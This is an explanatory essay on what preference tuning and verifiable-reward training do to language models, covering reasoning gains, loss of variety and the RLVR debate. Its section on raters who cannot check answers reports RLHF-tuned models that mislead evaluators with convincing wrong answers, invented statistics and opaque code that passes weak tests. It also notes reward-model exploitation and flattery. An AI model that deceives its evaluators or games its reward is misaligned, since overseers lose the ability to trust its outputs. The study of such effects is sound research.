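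Suppose a model solves a puzzle once in a thousand attempts before tuning and nine times in ten afterwards. Depending on what they mean by "ability", researchers can say that the model had it all along or that it has just gained it. Either way, a user who asks once is far more likely to get a solution after tuning. The hypothesis is plausible for the format of a letter or a summary, and the exam scores support it for recalled knowledge, but this doesn't show what a different reward could do for reasoning.

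### When raters can't check the answer

A rater can see that a polite letter has left out a complaint, but would find it much harder to see in a few minutes that a long program fails on unusual inputs. In such cases a rater may approve an answer because it is right or only because it looks right, and the ratings used to train the reward model don't distinguish between the two.

In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) tuned models on human ratings in the usual way. They asked people to judge the models' answers to tasks with known answers, both before and after the tuning.

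In one task, the model read a passage of about 5,000 tokens, chose between two answers to a question about it, and argued for its choice. Thirty-five experienced readers had three minutes to decide which answer was right. The researchers tried two reward models, one trained on general preferences between chatbots' answers and one trained on people's judgements of arguments about such passages. In the other task, the model wrote a program, and ten students with Python experience had ten minutes to judge it. They could run the program and write their own tests.

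The researchers had too few human judgements of programs to train a reward model, so they rewarded the model when its program passed the two simplest tests. They chose this rule because students in a pilot study had mostly relied on a few simple tests. The programming result therefore comes from an imitation of a hurried rater, whose verdicts correlated with people's (0.59) almost as well as people's did with each other's (0.63).

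Tuning barely improved the accuracy of the models' answers, but it raised people's approval of them. The table shows how much approval rose and how often people accepted wrong answers.

| Task and reward | Rise in approval | Wrong answers accepted before tuning | Wrong answers accepted after tuning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Questions, general preferences | 9.4 points | 46.7% | 70.2% |
| Questions, judgements of arguments | 6.0 points | 41.0% | 65.1% |
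| Programs, two simplest tests | 14.3 points | 29.6% | 47.9% |

When the model was tuned with a reward based on judgements of arguments, people misjudged 58.5% of its answers, more than the 50% expected from random guessing.

The student evaluators spent slightly longer on the tuned model's programs and wrote slightly more tests for them, so laziness doesn't explain their mistakes. These programs were harder to read than the untuned model's, with fewer helper functions and more tangled logic, and wrong ones could still pass every test a student wrote. In one example, a student caught the error in the untuned model's program, which passed 58.3% of the full set of tests, but missed the errors in the tuned model's, which passed only 26.8%.

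Both versions of the model invented evidence on the reading questions, but the tuned version's inventions were more convincing. It supported one wrong answer, about the economics of open-access journals, with made-up statistics, which an evaluator cited as a reason to agree.

This is good evidence that ordinary tuning can unintentionally make errors harder to catch, but we can infer little from it about how often this happens in a leading chatbot. The models had about 7 billion parameters, and for a stronger model, being right might be the easiest way to get approval. The time limit was also severe. A 5,000-token passage is roughly 3,700 words and would take most people about 15 minutes to read, so the evaluators had to rely on the argument they were given. Many people who use a chatbot to avoid reading a long document do the same.

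Training on human ratings can also reward flattery, because people don't always approve the right answer. Wen and colleagues cite earlier findings that people approve flawed answers more readily when the answers are assertive, long or flattering. The general reward model in their experiment learned from votes on a website where users ask their own questions and choose the better of two replies. A user who thinks a bad business plan is brilliant may well vote for the reply that agrees. Tuning can turn even a modest preference among voters into something the chatbot does almost every time, as the example of praise for the question shows.

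### How much of the failed reasoning comes from ratings?

RLHF is unlikely to be the main reason that early chatbots failed at unfamiliar puzzles. McCoy and colleagues predicted many of GPT-4's errors from pretraining alone, and RLHF hardly changed the model's average exam score. RLHF may still have weakened some skills in ways that the average doesn't show. It lowered InstructGPT's scores on several public tests, including DROP, which combines reading with arithmetic, though mixing ordinary text prediction into the training made these drops much smaller.

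Ratings seem to have done little to improve reasoning. Most of the requests were for writing. When a request did call for reasoning, training could make a rare correct solution more likely relative to a common wrong one only if raters noticed which was correct. In the puzzle of the farmer with the larger boat, for example, a rater who remembers the old riddle may approve the seven-crossing answer because they recognise it. The reward model then learns to score the recited answer highly.

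The case that RLHF hides failures is stronger. Before tuning, the question-answering model in Wen and colleagues' experiment often began by defending one answer and ended by defending the other, a sign to readers that something was wrong. After tuning, its arguments for wrong answers were more consistent, so readers often no longer had that sign. GPT-4's calibration also worsened, meaning that its internal probabilities became a poorer guide to when it was likely to be wrong.

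Reinforcement learning can instead reward answers for actually being correct. Wen and colleagues also trained models this way. Those models got more answers right and, when they were wrong, misled people far less often.

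## Why do tuned chatbots write so alike?

Early versions of ChatGPT tended to rhyme even when users asked for a poem that didn't. The essayist Gwern, in the undated overview *Generative AI mode collapse*, describes tuned models that refused to write unrhymed poetry and steered unrhymed drafts back towards rhyme. The untuned GPT-3 could easily write unrhymed verse, which suggests that the tendency came from later training.

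By 2026 the default had moved to free verse, at least in the poems that Katha Pollitt received, but the free verse was formulaic in its own way. Matthews and Hamilton (2026), in *Language Models are Lazy Poets*, found a similar narrowness in 1.1 million poems by 16 open models. The models had many words and rhymes available but relied on a small number of them and kept reusing the same opening phrases.

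Researchers often call this loss of variety "mode collapse", because the mode of a distribution is its most common value. Gwern points out that tuning often improves the default answer and that the lost variety shows only across many outputs, so someone who asks for a single poem can't see it.

### How a small preference becomes a habit

The formula for the ideal result of training on human ratings shows how rhyme could take over. Written out in full, with the rescaling, it is

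$$\pi^*(y \mid x) = \frac{\pi_0(y \mid x)\, e^{\,r(x,y)/\beta}}{Z(x)}, \qquad Z(x) = \sum_{y} \pi_0(y \mid x)\, e^{\,r(x,y)/\beta}$$

As before, $\pi_0$ is the starting model, $r$ is the reward and $\beta$ is the strength of the penalty. Dividing by $Z$ makes the probabilities add up to 1. To see why this is the best result, write the reward as $\beta \ln e^{r/\beta}$ and combine the logarithms. The quantity that training tries to raise becomes

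$$\sum_y \pi(y \mid x)\left[r(x,y) - \beta \ln \frac{\pi(y \mid x)}{\pi_0(y \mid x)}\right] = \beta \ln Z(x) - \beta \sum_y \pi(y \mid x) \ln \frac{\pi(y \mid x)}{\pi^*(y \mid x)}$$

Training can't change the first term on the right, because $Z$ depends only on the starting model and the rewards. The last sum is the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the chatbot and $\pi^*$. It is never negative, and it is zero only when the two are identical, so the total is highest when the chatbot matches $\pi^*$.

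Suppose 30% of a base model's poems rhyme, a rhyming poem earns one extra point of reward, and $\beta$ is 0.25. The factor for rhyming poems is then $e^4$, or about 54.6, and their share after ideal tuning is

$$\frac{0.3 \times 54.6}{0.3 \times 54.6 + 0.7} \approx 0.96$$

With $\beta$ at 1, the same extra point would raise the share only to 54%. The numbers are invented, but they show that unrhymed verse can almost disappear even if raters don't dislike it.

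This doesn't fully explain why ChatGPT rhymed when asked not to, since a careful rater would mark such a poem down. The reward model may have learned to score rhyming poems highly without learning to check what the user had asked for. That check is harder because models process text as tokens, chunks that don't directly represent spelling or sound. OpenAI hasn't said what caused the problem.

The reward model also scores each answer separately, so it doesn't penalise a chatbot for giving many users the same answer. If a user asks for a random number between 0 and 100, 42 is a good answer, and it scores just as well when the chatbot gives it to the next thousand users.

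### A taste for the familiar

Under this formula, poems that earn equal rewards keep their original proportions. So a bonus for rhyme can't explain why a model also reuses the same names, images and opening lines. One proposed explanation is typicality bias, which *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) describes as raters' systematic preference for familiar text over novel text.

Suppose several answers are equally good, but each gets a bonus of $\alpha \ln \pi_0(y \mid x)$, which is larger for text that the starting model finds more likely. The ideal chatbot then becomes

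$$\pi^*(y \mid x) \propto \pi_0(y \mid x)^{\,1+\alpha/\beta}$$

A base model might compare time to a river in 60% of its metaphors, to a thief in 30% and to a weaver in 10%. If $\alpha$ is twice $\beta$, tuning cubes these shares and rescales them to about 89%, 11% and 0.4%. The weaver almost disappears because raters found it less familiar, even though none of them thought it was a worse metaphor.

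The 2025 paper that proposed this explanation also proposed a remedy called Verbalized Sampling. Instead of asking for one joke about coffee, the user asks for five and the probability of each, then picks one at random according to those probabilities. This changes the model's task from producing the most typical joke to describing a range of jokes, which it still has the knowledge to do.

Liu's *The Alignment Tax* (2026) summarises earlier results in which preference tuning cut a measure of variety from 20.8% to 10.8%, and Verbalized Sampling recovered 66.8% of the base model's variety. However, *No Single Best Model for Diversity* (2026) reports that Verbalized Sampling did about as well as asking for all the answers at once, or worse. Much of the benefit may therefore come from letting the model see its earlier answers and avoid repeating them, not from the probabilities. Either way, a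 prompt couldn't restore variety that tuning had erased from the model.

### Which stage narrows the writing?

To compare the stages of training, researchers need copies of one model saved after each stage. In *Narrative Flattening*, Li, Zhu and colleagues (2026) used four such copies of OLMo, an open model with 32 billion parameters. OLMo's preference tuning used direct preference optimisation (DPO), which, like RLHF, learns from comparisons between answers, but does so without a separate reward model.

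The researchers cut off 3,023 short stories from *The New Yorker* at various points, had each copy of the model continue them, and compared the continuations with what the human authors had written. They used a second program to turn the style of each text into a list of numbers, then measured how much the style varied from story to story and how much it differed from the human authors' style.

| Version | Variation in style across stories (human = 1) | Distance from human style |
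|---|---|---|
| Base model | 6.03 | 0.25 |
| After supervised fine-tuning | 0.84 | 0.41 |
| After preference tuning | 0.49 | 0.53 |
| After RLVR | 0.52 | 0.52 |

The base model's style was inconsistent and too dramatic, so its sixfold variation was not a sign of talent. About 47% of its sentences expressed conflict, compared with about 20% of the human ones. By the end of training, tuning had cut this to 7.5%, well below the human level. Surprise and curiosity followed the same pattern, while neutral sentences rose from 13% to 45%.

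Variation across stories fell mostly during supervised fine-tuning, before the model had learned from any comparisons. Part of that drop may be due to a change in the prompt, because the base model received only the start of the story, while the later versions also received an instruction to continue it.

Preference tuning seems to reduce variety more than fine-tuning does when the model continues the same story several times. Each version of the model wrote five continuations from each cut-off point, and the variation among the five fell to 83% of the base model's level after fine-tuning, then to around 40% after preference tuning. Fine-tuning seems mainly to have taught the model to use one style for every story.

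Li and colleagues found that the tuned model moved further from stories in *The New Yorker*, which employs good editors, than from amateur ones. They use this to answer the argument that tuning only does what a good editor does, by cutting melodrama and keeping the style consistent. They didn't ask readers whether the continuations felt flat, though, and they tested no poems.

Liu's own experiments used factual questions. Across 200 questions, ten answers to the same question fell into an average of 9.26 groups when they came from the base version of Qwen3-14B and 3.58 when they came from the tuned version. A program put two answers in the same group if they shared enough pairs of adjacent letters.

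That contrast depends heavily on keeping answers short. Liu limited answers to 40 tokens, and raising the limit to 200 on a sample of 50 questions increased the tuned model's average from 3.02 groups to 8.30. Tuned models from two other families averaged more than seven groups even with short answers.

Liu blames preference tuning for the narrowing but also concludes that the effect depends on the training recipe. The figures support the second claim better. In one family with saved copies of each stage, the average number of groups fell from 9.28 to 8.63 after fine-tuning and to 8.01 after preference tuning, so the two stages contributed about equally. In another, it fell from 9.46 to 9.02 after fine-tuning, then rose to 9.31 after preference tuning and RLVR.

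### Different companies, similar answers

If each company's raters had their own tastes, each tuned chatbot might repeat itself but still differ from the others. In *Artificial Hivemind*, Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025) tested whether models differ in this way by giving 25 of them the same 100 open-ended requests and collecting 50 answers per request from each model. They turned each answer into a vector and measured similarity on a scale where 1 means that two vectors point the same way.

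In 79% of cases, a single model's answers to the same request had an average similarity above 0.8. Answers from different models were almost as alike, with averages between 0.71 and 0.82. When asked to describe slim iPhone cases with bold designs, DeepSeek-V3 and GPT-4o both wrote "Elevate your iPhone with our" and "with bold, eye-catching". Two of Alibaba's Qwen models wrote identical mottos for a self-help page.

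In the best-known example, the researchers asked for a metaphor about time. On a two-dimensional plot, the answers formed two main clusters, one describing time as a river and the other as a weaver.

*How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?* (Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues, 2026) repeated this test with 15 newer models and found one dominant idea instead of two. A river appeared in 80.5% of the 750 answers and a weaver in 13.6%. Many other images appeared occasionally, including a pickpocket and a glacier. Time was one of the least varied of the 12 topics tested, so the results for time overstate how similar the answers usually are.

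Schaeffer and colleagues' more important objection concerns the similarity scores. Jiang and colleagues reported for reference that answers to unrelated requests score between 0.1 and 0.2, but acknowledged that the comparison wasn't matched. Two metaphors about time will resemble each other more than a metaphor resembles a description of a phone case, even if one compares time to a river and the other to a candle. Schaeffer and colleagues found that 20–32% of pairs of answers to the same request scored above 0.8 even when their ideas differed. Pairs in the original study scored above 0.8 two to three times as often, so some excess similarity remains.

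Neither team collected human answers to the same requests, so the studies show that chatbots concentrate on a few ideas, but not how much more than people do. A thousand people asked for a metaphor about time might also often write about rivers, though probably not in four answers out of five.

The reason different companies' chatbots write alike is also uncertain. Jiang and colleagues suggest that the companies may share data sources or train on text that other models wrote. Gwern likewise argues that ChatGPT's style has spread because developers use it to write, rewrite and grade the material they train other models on. A company's chatbot could then pick up that style even if the company hired no raters who prefer it.

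### Sameness without RLHF

Mode collapse can occur without reinforcement learning, as an early and much-discussed example showed. When users asked OpenAI's 2022 model text-davinci-002 for a random number between 0 and 100, it strongly favoured 97, while GPT-3 spread its choices fairly evenly, with a slight preference for 42. People who studied text-davinci-002 attributed this to RLHF for months before learning that OpenAI hadn't used RLHF on it. OpenAI had used the same human feedback data with a method it called similar but slightly different, so the raters' preferences may still have contributed.

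Fortier, Chen and West (2026), in *Is Convergence Inevitable?*, attribute more of the similarity to pretraining. They gave the 100 requests from *Artificial Hivemind* to saved copies of four open models from different stages of training. The answers were already very similar after supervised fine-tuning, and preference tuning and RLVR made them only slightly more so.

To find out whether fine-tuning creates the sameness or reveals it, researchers trained the base version of Llama 3.1 8B on 950 general examples and 30 metaphors. None of the metaphors concerned the five topics they planned to test or used the images they expected. For four of the five topics, the tuned model still used one image clearly more often than any other.

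The researchers then added one metaphor for each topic to the training examples. When they added the image that the model already used most, its share rose to 48–92%, depending on the topic. When they added the sixth most common image, its share reached only 1–12%. Food images had no visible effect. After training on an example that began "Time is a sandwich", the model still compared time to a river in 48% of cases.

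Fortier and colleagues' experiment shows that a model learns a familiar image from far fewer examples than a strange one. They conclude that fine-tuning can amplify a preference but not introduce one. This is too strong, because the model did learn the sandwich image once they included the example five to seven times.

They also tested base models directly. When the prompt began "Here is a metaphor about time", Llama's base model compared time to various things, including a rubber band and a worm. When the researchers put "Sure! Happy to help." before the same words, it compared time to a river 87% of the time. The base versions of OLMo 3 and Qwen3 compared it to a thief 85% and 76% of the time.

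A base model has learned from many kinds of writer, and an ordinary prompt doesn't determine which kind it will imitate. Once the text includes a cheerful offer of help, the model continues in that voice. Fine-tuning may narrow the writing similarly, by making the model write as the same helpful assistant every time, even if no rater has preferred one metaphor to another.

However, this evidence can't fully separate the effects of pretraining from those of tuning. The base models in the study date from 2024 or later, when chatbot conversations were already common on the web. The phrase "Sure! Happy to help" may therefore lead a base model to imitate tuned chatbots in its training data. If so, some of the sameness came from the tuning of earlier chatbots. Fortier and colleagues didn't examine the pretraining data. They also studied only five metaphor topics in detail and fine-tuned only one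 model.

Li and colleagues, however, cite work by Sil Hamilton and David Mimno that traces the recurring names, settings and professions in chatbots' stories to preference data, which records raters' judgements, rather than to pretraining text. The two explanations are compatible, because the formula for ideal tuning starts from the base model's probabilities. Pretraining can make the river the most likely image, fine-tuning can lead the model to imitate the kind of writer who would choose it, and training on ratings can then make the model choose it almost every time. The evidence doesn't yet show how much each stage contributes, and this probably differs between models.

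### Why a poem loses more than a summary

Two summaries of the same report should contain the same main points. If they differ a great deal, at least one has probably left out something important. Li and colleagues therefore describe reduced variation as desirable in summaries but a fault in fiction. It is also desirable in many factual answers. In Liu's experiment, for example, the tuned model said in all ten attempts that swallowed watermelon seeds pass through the body harmlessly. Stock phrases also do little harm in a polite letter.

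Part of a poem's value lies in how it differs from other poems. Time as a river is a reasonable image, and someone who reads it in a birthday card may like it. A magazine editor who finds it in forty submissions will soon tire of it, even though each poem is as good as it would have been alone. This helps explain how ordinary readers could rate single AI poems highly while people who read many of them complain of sameness.

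Tuning towards the familiar also makes a chatbot less likely to write an excellent poem. A rater who spends a minute comparing two poems will probably reject an odd one, and will usually be right to. But some of the best poems are also odd, and a chatbot that has learned to avoid odd poems will seldom write one of these.

Users can recover some variety by asking for it. Schaeffer and colleagues found that prompting reliably increased the measured variety of chatbots' answers, and guidance on form also improved the Korean poems. But the user then does much of a poet's work, because they have to know what to ask for and choose among the results.

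## Does training on checkable answers teach new ways of reasoning?

People who rate a chatbot's answers sometimes approve a convincing but wrong one. Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) replaces their judgement with a program that checks the answer. Models trained this way solve far more problems in mathematics and code than the chatbots of 2023 did. Researchers disagree about whether the training teaches new ways of reasoning or only makes a model more reliable at using what it learned in pretraining.

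### How DeepSeek trained a model by trial and error

The best-known public description of RLVR is *DeepSeek-R1* (2025). DeepSeek's researchers trained DeepSeek-R1-Zero without example answers because they suspected that human examples would limit what the model could discover. Each training step went like this:

1. The model wrote 16 attempts at each of 32 questions with known answers. The prompt asked only for the reasoning first and the answer after it.
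2. A program checked every attempt. In mathematics it compared the final answer with the correct one, and in programming it ran the code on a set of tests. Attempts also earned credit for following the required layout.
3. The program compared each attempt with the average for the same question.
4. Training made the attempts that beat the average more likely and the others less likely.

The comparison gives each attempt a number called its advantage:

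$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \text{mean}(r_1, \dots, r_{16})}{\text{std}(r_1, \dots, r_{16})}$$

Here $r_i$ is the reward for attempt $i$, and std is the standard deviation. Suppose a correct answer earns 1 and a wrong one 0, ignoring credit for layout. If 4 of the 16 attempts are correct, each correct one has an advantage of 1.73 and each wrong one −0.58. If only one is correct, its advantage is 3.87, so training reinforces a rare success more strongly than a common one.

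Training scores only the final answer, not the reasoning that led to it. Every token in an attempt gets the same advantage, so training also reinforces a pointless remark in a successful attempt and discourages a good idea in a failed one. But good ideas turn up more often in successful attempts, so over many attempts training tends to favour them.

DeepSeek penalised the model for moving away from its starting point, as developers do when they train on human ratings, but set the strength of the penalty, $\beta$, to only 0.001. Under the formula for ideal tuning, one extra point of reward would multiply an answer's odds by $e^{1000}$, so the penalty hardly limits what the model can learn. Learning is limited instead by which attempts the model happens to make.

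Training ran for 10,400 steps, or about 5.3 million attempts. On the 2024 problems of the AIME, an American mathematics competition for strong school students, R1-Zero's accuracy on a single attempt rose from 15.6% to 77.9%, well above the average human competitor's score. Its answers also grew longer, and it began to check its work and try other approaches. At one point it suddenly started to write "wait" much more often while reconsidering a solution, which the researchers called an "aha moment".

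R1-Zero was a poor chatbot because it mixed Chinese and English, produced reasoning that was hard to read, and had limited writing ability. To produce DeepSeek-R1, the company added thousands of example answers and some training on preferences. It used preference rewards in only the last 400 of the 1,700 steps in the final stage, because with more steps the model could learn to exploit the reward model's mistakes.

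### When every attempt fails

If all 16 attempts at a question are wrong, every reward is zero and so is the average. Every advantage is therefore zero, and the question has no effect on the model unless the attempts differ in layout. The same happens when all 16 are right. Cai, Fang and colleagues (2026) point out in *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* that the training therefore gets the least information from the problems that most need a new approach.

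A model that solves a problem in 5% of its attempts has a 44% chance of failing 16 times in a row, and the chance rises to more than 98% if it solves the problem only once in a thousand attempts. R1-Zero went through its training questions only 1.6 times, so most questions that hard would never have produced a correct attempt to reinforce.

This doesn't prove that RLVR must stay close to what the base model can do. When the model practises on problems it sometimes solves, training changes parameters it also uses on harder ones, so it may become able to solve harder problems it has never practised on.

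### One attempt or sixty-four

To find out whether training has added an ability, researchers compare the base model with the tuned one over many attempts. Pass@k is the share of problems for which at least one of $k$ attempts is correct. If a model has a probability $p$ of solving a problem on each independent attempt, its chance of solving it at least once is

$$1-(1-p)^k$$

If $p$, the chance of solving the problem in one attempt, is 5%, the model solves it at least once in 64 attempts about 96% of the time. Raising $p$ to 60% through training makes a correct answer twelve times as likely for someone who asks once, but it raises the chance of at least one success in 64 attempts by only about four percentage points. Training has made the model more reliable on a problem it could already solve.

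A tuned model can even fall behind its base model at large $k$. The table shows an invented case with two problems.

| | Success per attempt on problem A | Success per attempt on problem B | Average pass@1 | Average pass@64 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 5% | 5% | 5% | 96% |
| Tuned model | 90% | 0% | 45% | 50% |

The tuned model is nine times as accurate on a single attempt, but it no longer solves problem B at all. This can happen if training strengthens the approach that works on problem A until the model stops using the one that solves problem B. Tuned chatbots lose their rarer metaphors in a similar way.

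### The case that training only selects

Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, found this crossover in real models. They tested Qwen and Llama models on mathematics, and ran further tests on code and on questions about images. The tuned models did better with one attempt per problem, but the base models overtook them on all the mathematics tests when given tens or hundreds of attempts. On one of these tests, Minerva, a base model with 32 billion parameters solved about 9% more of the problems within 128 attempts than its tuned version.

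As training went on, accuracy on a single attempt rose while pass@256 fell. The base models also already produced the kinds of solutions that the tuned models gave. Yue and colleagues conclude that current RLVR helps a model find correct solutions more efficiently but doesn't give it new patterns of reasoning. Distillation, which trains a model on solutions written by a stronger one, did extend the range of problems a model could solve.

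Lucky guesses could explain part of this result. Every answer in the AIME is a whole number from 0 to 999, so random guessing would have about a 23% chance of getting a given problem right at least once in 256 attempts. A base model's answers vary more than a tuned model's, which would give it more chances to guess correctly.

Yue and colleagues checked for lucky guesses by reading the working on the hardest problems that the models had solved. On GSM8K, a test of school mathematics, the base model had solved 25 such problems, and at least one attempt used correct reasoning for 24 of them. On the AIME, it had correct reasoning for five of the six problems that the researchers could judge. Six problems is a small sample, but the results on code support the same conclusion, because it is almost impossible to write a program that passes every test by luck. Some of the base model's correct AIME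 solutions were long and returned to earlier steps to check them. R1-Zero's practice of stopping to write "wait" may therefore have existed before training and become common through it.

Du, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?*, examined 29 GSM8K problems that a small model, Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, solved after RLVR but had got wrong before it when always choosing the most likely next token. When they sampled answers from the original model instead, it solved 78% of these problems within 8 attempts, 91% within 16 and all 29 within 64.

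The original model already solved these problems in 23.5% of single attempts. The result therefore shows that training made the model more reliable on fairly easy problems, but not what would happen on problems the model almost never solves.

Du and colleagues also found that much of the early improvement in a second small model came from formatting. After brief training, the share of its answers that were both correct and in the required format rose from 5.0% to 17.5%, while the share correct in any format changed much less. The internal features that grew strongest corresponded mostly to things like line breaks, arithmetic signs and the start of a new step. When the researchers strengthened these features in the original model, without further training, it scored about as well as the tuned model.

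### Gains from random rewards

If a model improves because a program rewards correct answers, it shouldn't improve when the rewards have nothing to do with correctness. Shao and colleagues tested this in "Spurious Rewards" (2025). According to *Spurious Rewards Paradox* (2026), they found that models such as Qwen2.5-Math improved substantially even when the rewards were random or favoured wrong answers. *Reasoning or Memorization?* (2025) lists three versions of the test, which reward attempts by coin toss, reward only wrong answers, or reward attempts that match a wrong answer the model often gives.

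A coin toss contains no information about mathematics, so the improvement must have come from something already in the model. One explanation is contamination, meaning that the test problems were in Qwen2.5-Math's earlier training data. Almost any further training might then lead it to recall the answers more often. *Reasoning or Memorization?* attributes unreliable results in this field to contamination, and *Spurious Rewards Paradox* describes changes inside the model that seem to switch it from reasoning to recall. But *Spurious Rewards Paradox* counts a question as leaked if the model got it wrong before the further training and right afterwards. A model that had only learned to format its answers correctly would produce the same pattern.

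*Exploration vs Exploitation* (2025) proposes another mechanism, in which random rewards mainly change the model's entropy, a measure of how widely it spreads its probability over different tokens. With lower entropy, a model follows its most probable line of reasoning more consistently, and for some models that line is usually a good one. The researchers believe that contamination isn't the cause, because their training problems don't appear among the listed sources for Qwen2.5-Math.

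Both explanations make it risky to draw conclusions about RLVR from Qwen models alone, and most of the studies in this dispute rely on them. Contamination would also weaken the case that training only selects from reasoning the base model can already do. A base model that has seen the answer to a GSM8K problem might produce it from memory within 64 attempts, which wouldn't show that it could already solve the problem by reasoning.

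### The case that training can add abilities

Yue and colleagues limited their conclusion to the methods of the time. They suggested that longer training, or tasks in which a model interacts with its surroundings over many turns, might achieve more.

*ProRL*, a 2025 paper, used longer training, and both Cai and colleagues and Du and colleagues cite it as evidence that RLVR can extend what a model can solve. Du and colleagues saw a smaller effect of this kind. When their training seemed to have levelled off, they restarted it for another 2,000 steps, and the share of correct answers rose from 30.0% to 40.8%. This share counts correct answers in any format, so the gain can't be due to layout. But it measures single attempts, so it doesn't show that the original model couldn't solve the extra problems.

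Cai and colleagues tried to give the training something to work with on problems where every attempt failed. Their method has three stages:

1. The model attempts every training problem 256 times, which shows which problems it can solve easily, rarely or not at all.
2. It studies a teacher's worked solutions to 20 problems, 10 that it rarely solves and 10 just beyond its reach.
3. It trains by ordinary RLVR on problems of suitable difficulty.

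The researchers ran these stages three times on each of five models with 7 or 8 billion parameters. On two years of the AIME and a set of 500 other problems, this raised average pass@256 by 9.8 percentage points over the starting models, while ordinary RLVR lowered it by 0.5 points. Across the five models, the starting model failed all 256 attempts at a problem in 538 cases. The trained models solved 226 of these, but failed 38 problems that the starting models had solved.

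It is hard to say how much of this gain came from reinforcement learning, because the model also had the teacher's solutions. Yue and colleagues had already found that a stronger model's solutions can teach new reasoning patterns, and 20 well-chosen examples per round may do the same on a small scale.

Some of the starting scores also look suspiciously low. One of the five models was a small reasoning model that DeepSeek built using its larger R1, yet it solved none of the AIME 2024 problems on the first attempt and only 16.7% within 256 attempts. The test conditions may have held it back, for example by cutting off long answers. If so, part of the improvement may have come from learning to work within those conditions.

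The average for ordinary RLVR hides large differences between models. On the AIME 2025 problems, it raised the pass@256 of Qwen3-8B from 12.2% to 36.7%, slightly more than the new method did, but lowered the Llama model's score from 20% to 10%. A year's AIME has 30 problems, so a change of ten percentage points is only three problems. Even so, these results don't fit a rule that RLVR never expands the range of problems a model can solve.

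*KARL* (2026), from the software company Databricks, tested longer tasks in which a model must search a collection of documents many times before it answers. The researchers trained the model GLM 4.5 Air to write reports on biomedical questions. After three rounds of training, the better of its two attempts scored higher on average than the best of the original model's sixteen. This suggests that training did more than make good answers more frequent, because the original model did not catch up even with eight times as many attempts.

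The paper describes this as solving, in two attempts, problems that the original model can't solve in sixteen. That slightly overstates the result, because the score measures the share of required facts that a report contains, not whether the problem was solved.

In another experiment, the Databricks team trained the model on questions with short factual answers, using only those that the original model had answered correctly in some of its 16 attempts. After training, the model could sometimes answer 37.2% of the questions that the original had failed all 16 times, although it had never trained on them. Practice on manageable questions helped with harder ones, which is the indirect way around the problem of failed attempts.

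Sixteen attempts are too few to show that the original model couldn't answer a question. If it had a 5% chance of answering correctly on each attempt, it would still fail all 16 attempts 44% of the time, so it might have answered some of that 37.2% with more attempts. The base models in Yue and colleagues' study often needed tens or hundreds of attempts to catch up with the trained models.

However, the KARL paper found that some skills had improved. The original model tended to repeat similar searches, while the trained one found 37% more distinct documents on the factual questions. More attempts don't help much if the model repeats the same unproductive searches in each one. The trained model also became better at condensing its own notes when they grew too long. When the original model searched and the trained model only condensed the notes, accuracy rose from 44% to 54%.

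### Choosing, refining and chaining

Knowing which methods a model had before training makes it easier to see what it learned. In *Select and Improve*, Krishnamurthy, Huang and Rajaraman (2026) taught a small Qwen model a made-up arithmetic with 11 numbers, in which 10 is followed by 0 and every number has an arbitrary name. Written with ordinary numbers, one kind of problem might be "Start with 7, add 3, then add 10", which gives 9. The other kind asks for the starting number, as in "I add 3 to a number, then add 10, and get 9. What was the number?"

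The researchers used example answers to teach two methods to different versions of the model. The forward method follows the operations in order, which suits the first kind of problem. The backward method starts from the result and undoes each operation, which suits the second. One version learned only the forward method, another learned only the backward method, and a third learned both but used one or the other at random. All three got about 80% of short problems right.

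They then trained each version by RLVR on longer problems. The version that knew both methods learned which to use for each kind of problem, and its accuracy rose to at least 95%. The forward-only version levelled off at about 60% and the backward-only version at about 50%. Each of these two improved on problems that suited its method and made essentially no progress on the rest.

The forward-only version could solve more than half of the short reverse problems, so it had some successes to build on. Undoing a sum is also familiar from school mathematics, which surely appeared in the model's pretraining data. Yet the model never switched to the backward method, and Krishnamurthy and colleagues saw no new method emerge in any of their experiments. They found that training taught the model to choose the right method and made the methods more reliable. They count learning to chain more steps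 together as a gain in reliability. This kind of improvement required training problems that were harder than the examples the model had learned from.

The experiment used one small model and two prepared methods, so it doesn't rule out a larger model inventing a third. It shows that the variety of methods a model knows before RLVR can matter more than RLVR itself. DeepSeek's researchers had a related worry when they skipped human examples, because a narrow set of examples can leave a model with only one way to work.

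Zhang, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *What RL Brings to Reasoning*, measured how many of a model's token choices must change to reproduce the gain from RLVR. They compared Qwen3-4B-Base with an RLVR-trained version on 120 AIME problems. Training had raised accuracy on a single attempt from 10.0% to 19.3%. They then had the base model write the solutions, but used the trained model's token wherever the two models' most likely next tokens differed. This replaced only about 4% of tokens and raised accuracy to 18.4%, recovering 90.5% of the gain.

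The trained model almost always began with "Alright", and just making the base model start with that word recovered 35% of the gain. This resembles how base models compared time to a river after a cheerful offer of help. "Alright" may lead the base model to imitate text in which someone works through a problem carefully.

Later choices contributed more to the benefit. In one AIME problem, the base model counted two overlapping sets of solutions without allowing for the overlap, while the trained model checked for it. Simple rules for inserting words such as "wait" didn't reproduce the benefit, so it matters when the model reconsiders. Each token taken from the trained model also affects everything the base model writes after it, and the mixed solutions were almost twice as long as the base model's own.

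These results complicate the idea that RLVR only makes likely answers more likely. Zhang and colleagues tried to get that effect without training, using a sampling method that favours answers to which the base model already assigns high probability. The method did not consistently improve performance on the AIME. It also produced more answers that repeated themselves or never reached a conclusion, so a better sampling method might help more.

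Borrowing a few tokens kept more of the base model's variety than full training did. Within 256 attempts at each problem, the mixture solved 67.5% of them and the trained model 61.4%. Better reasoning therefore doesn't have to bring the narrowing that Yue and colleagues observed, although running two models at once takes too much computation to be a practical remedy.

A model can also improve a great deal without learning the ideas a person would use. Nagar and Tan (2026), in *Reasoning or Pattern Exploitation?*, trained three small models to play noughts and crosses. The trained models chose a best move in 27–76% of positions, depending on the model and the training. Untrained models made to use the same answer format did so in 0.4–8.0% of positions, so better formatting can't explain the difference.

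But when the researchers rotated or reflected a board, their best model chose the corresponding move only about 57% of the time. A position can have several equally good moves, so even a perfect player might not be fully consistent. Inside the model, training mostly made information about how far the game had progressed more prominent, which was available in the prompt. Concepts such as the fork, a move that creates two threats at once, remained weak. Nagar and Tan conclude that training reorganised information the model already had and didn't add new concepts.

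### What a rare solution is worth

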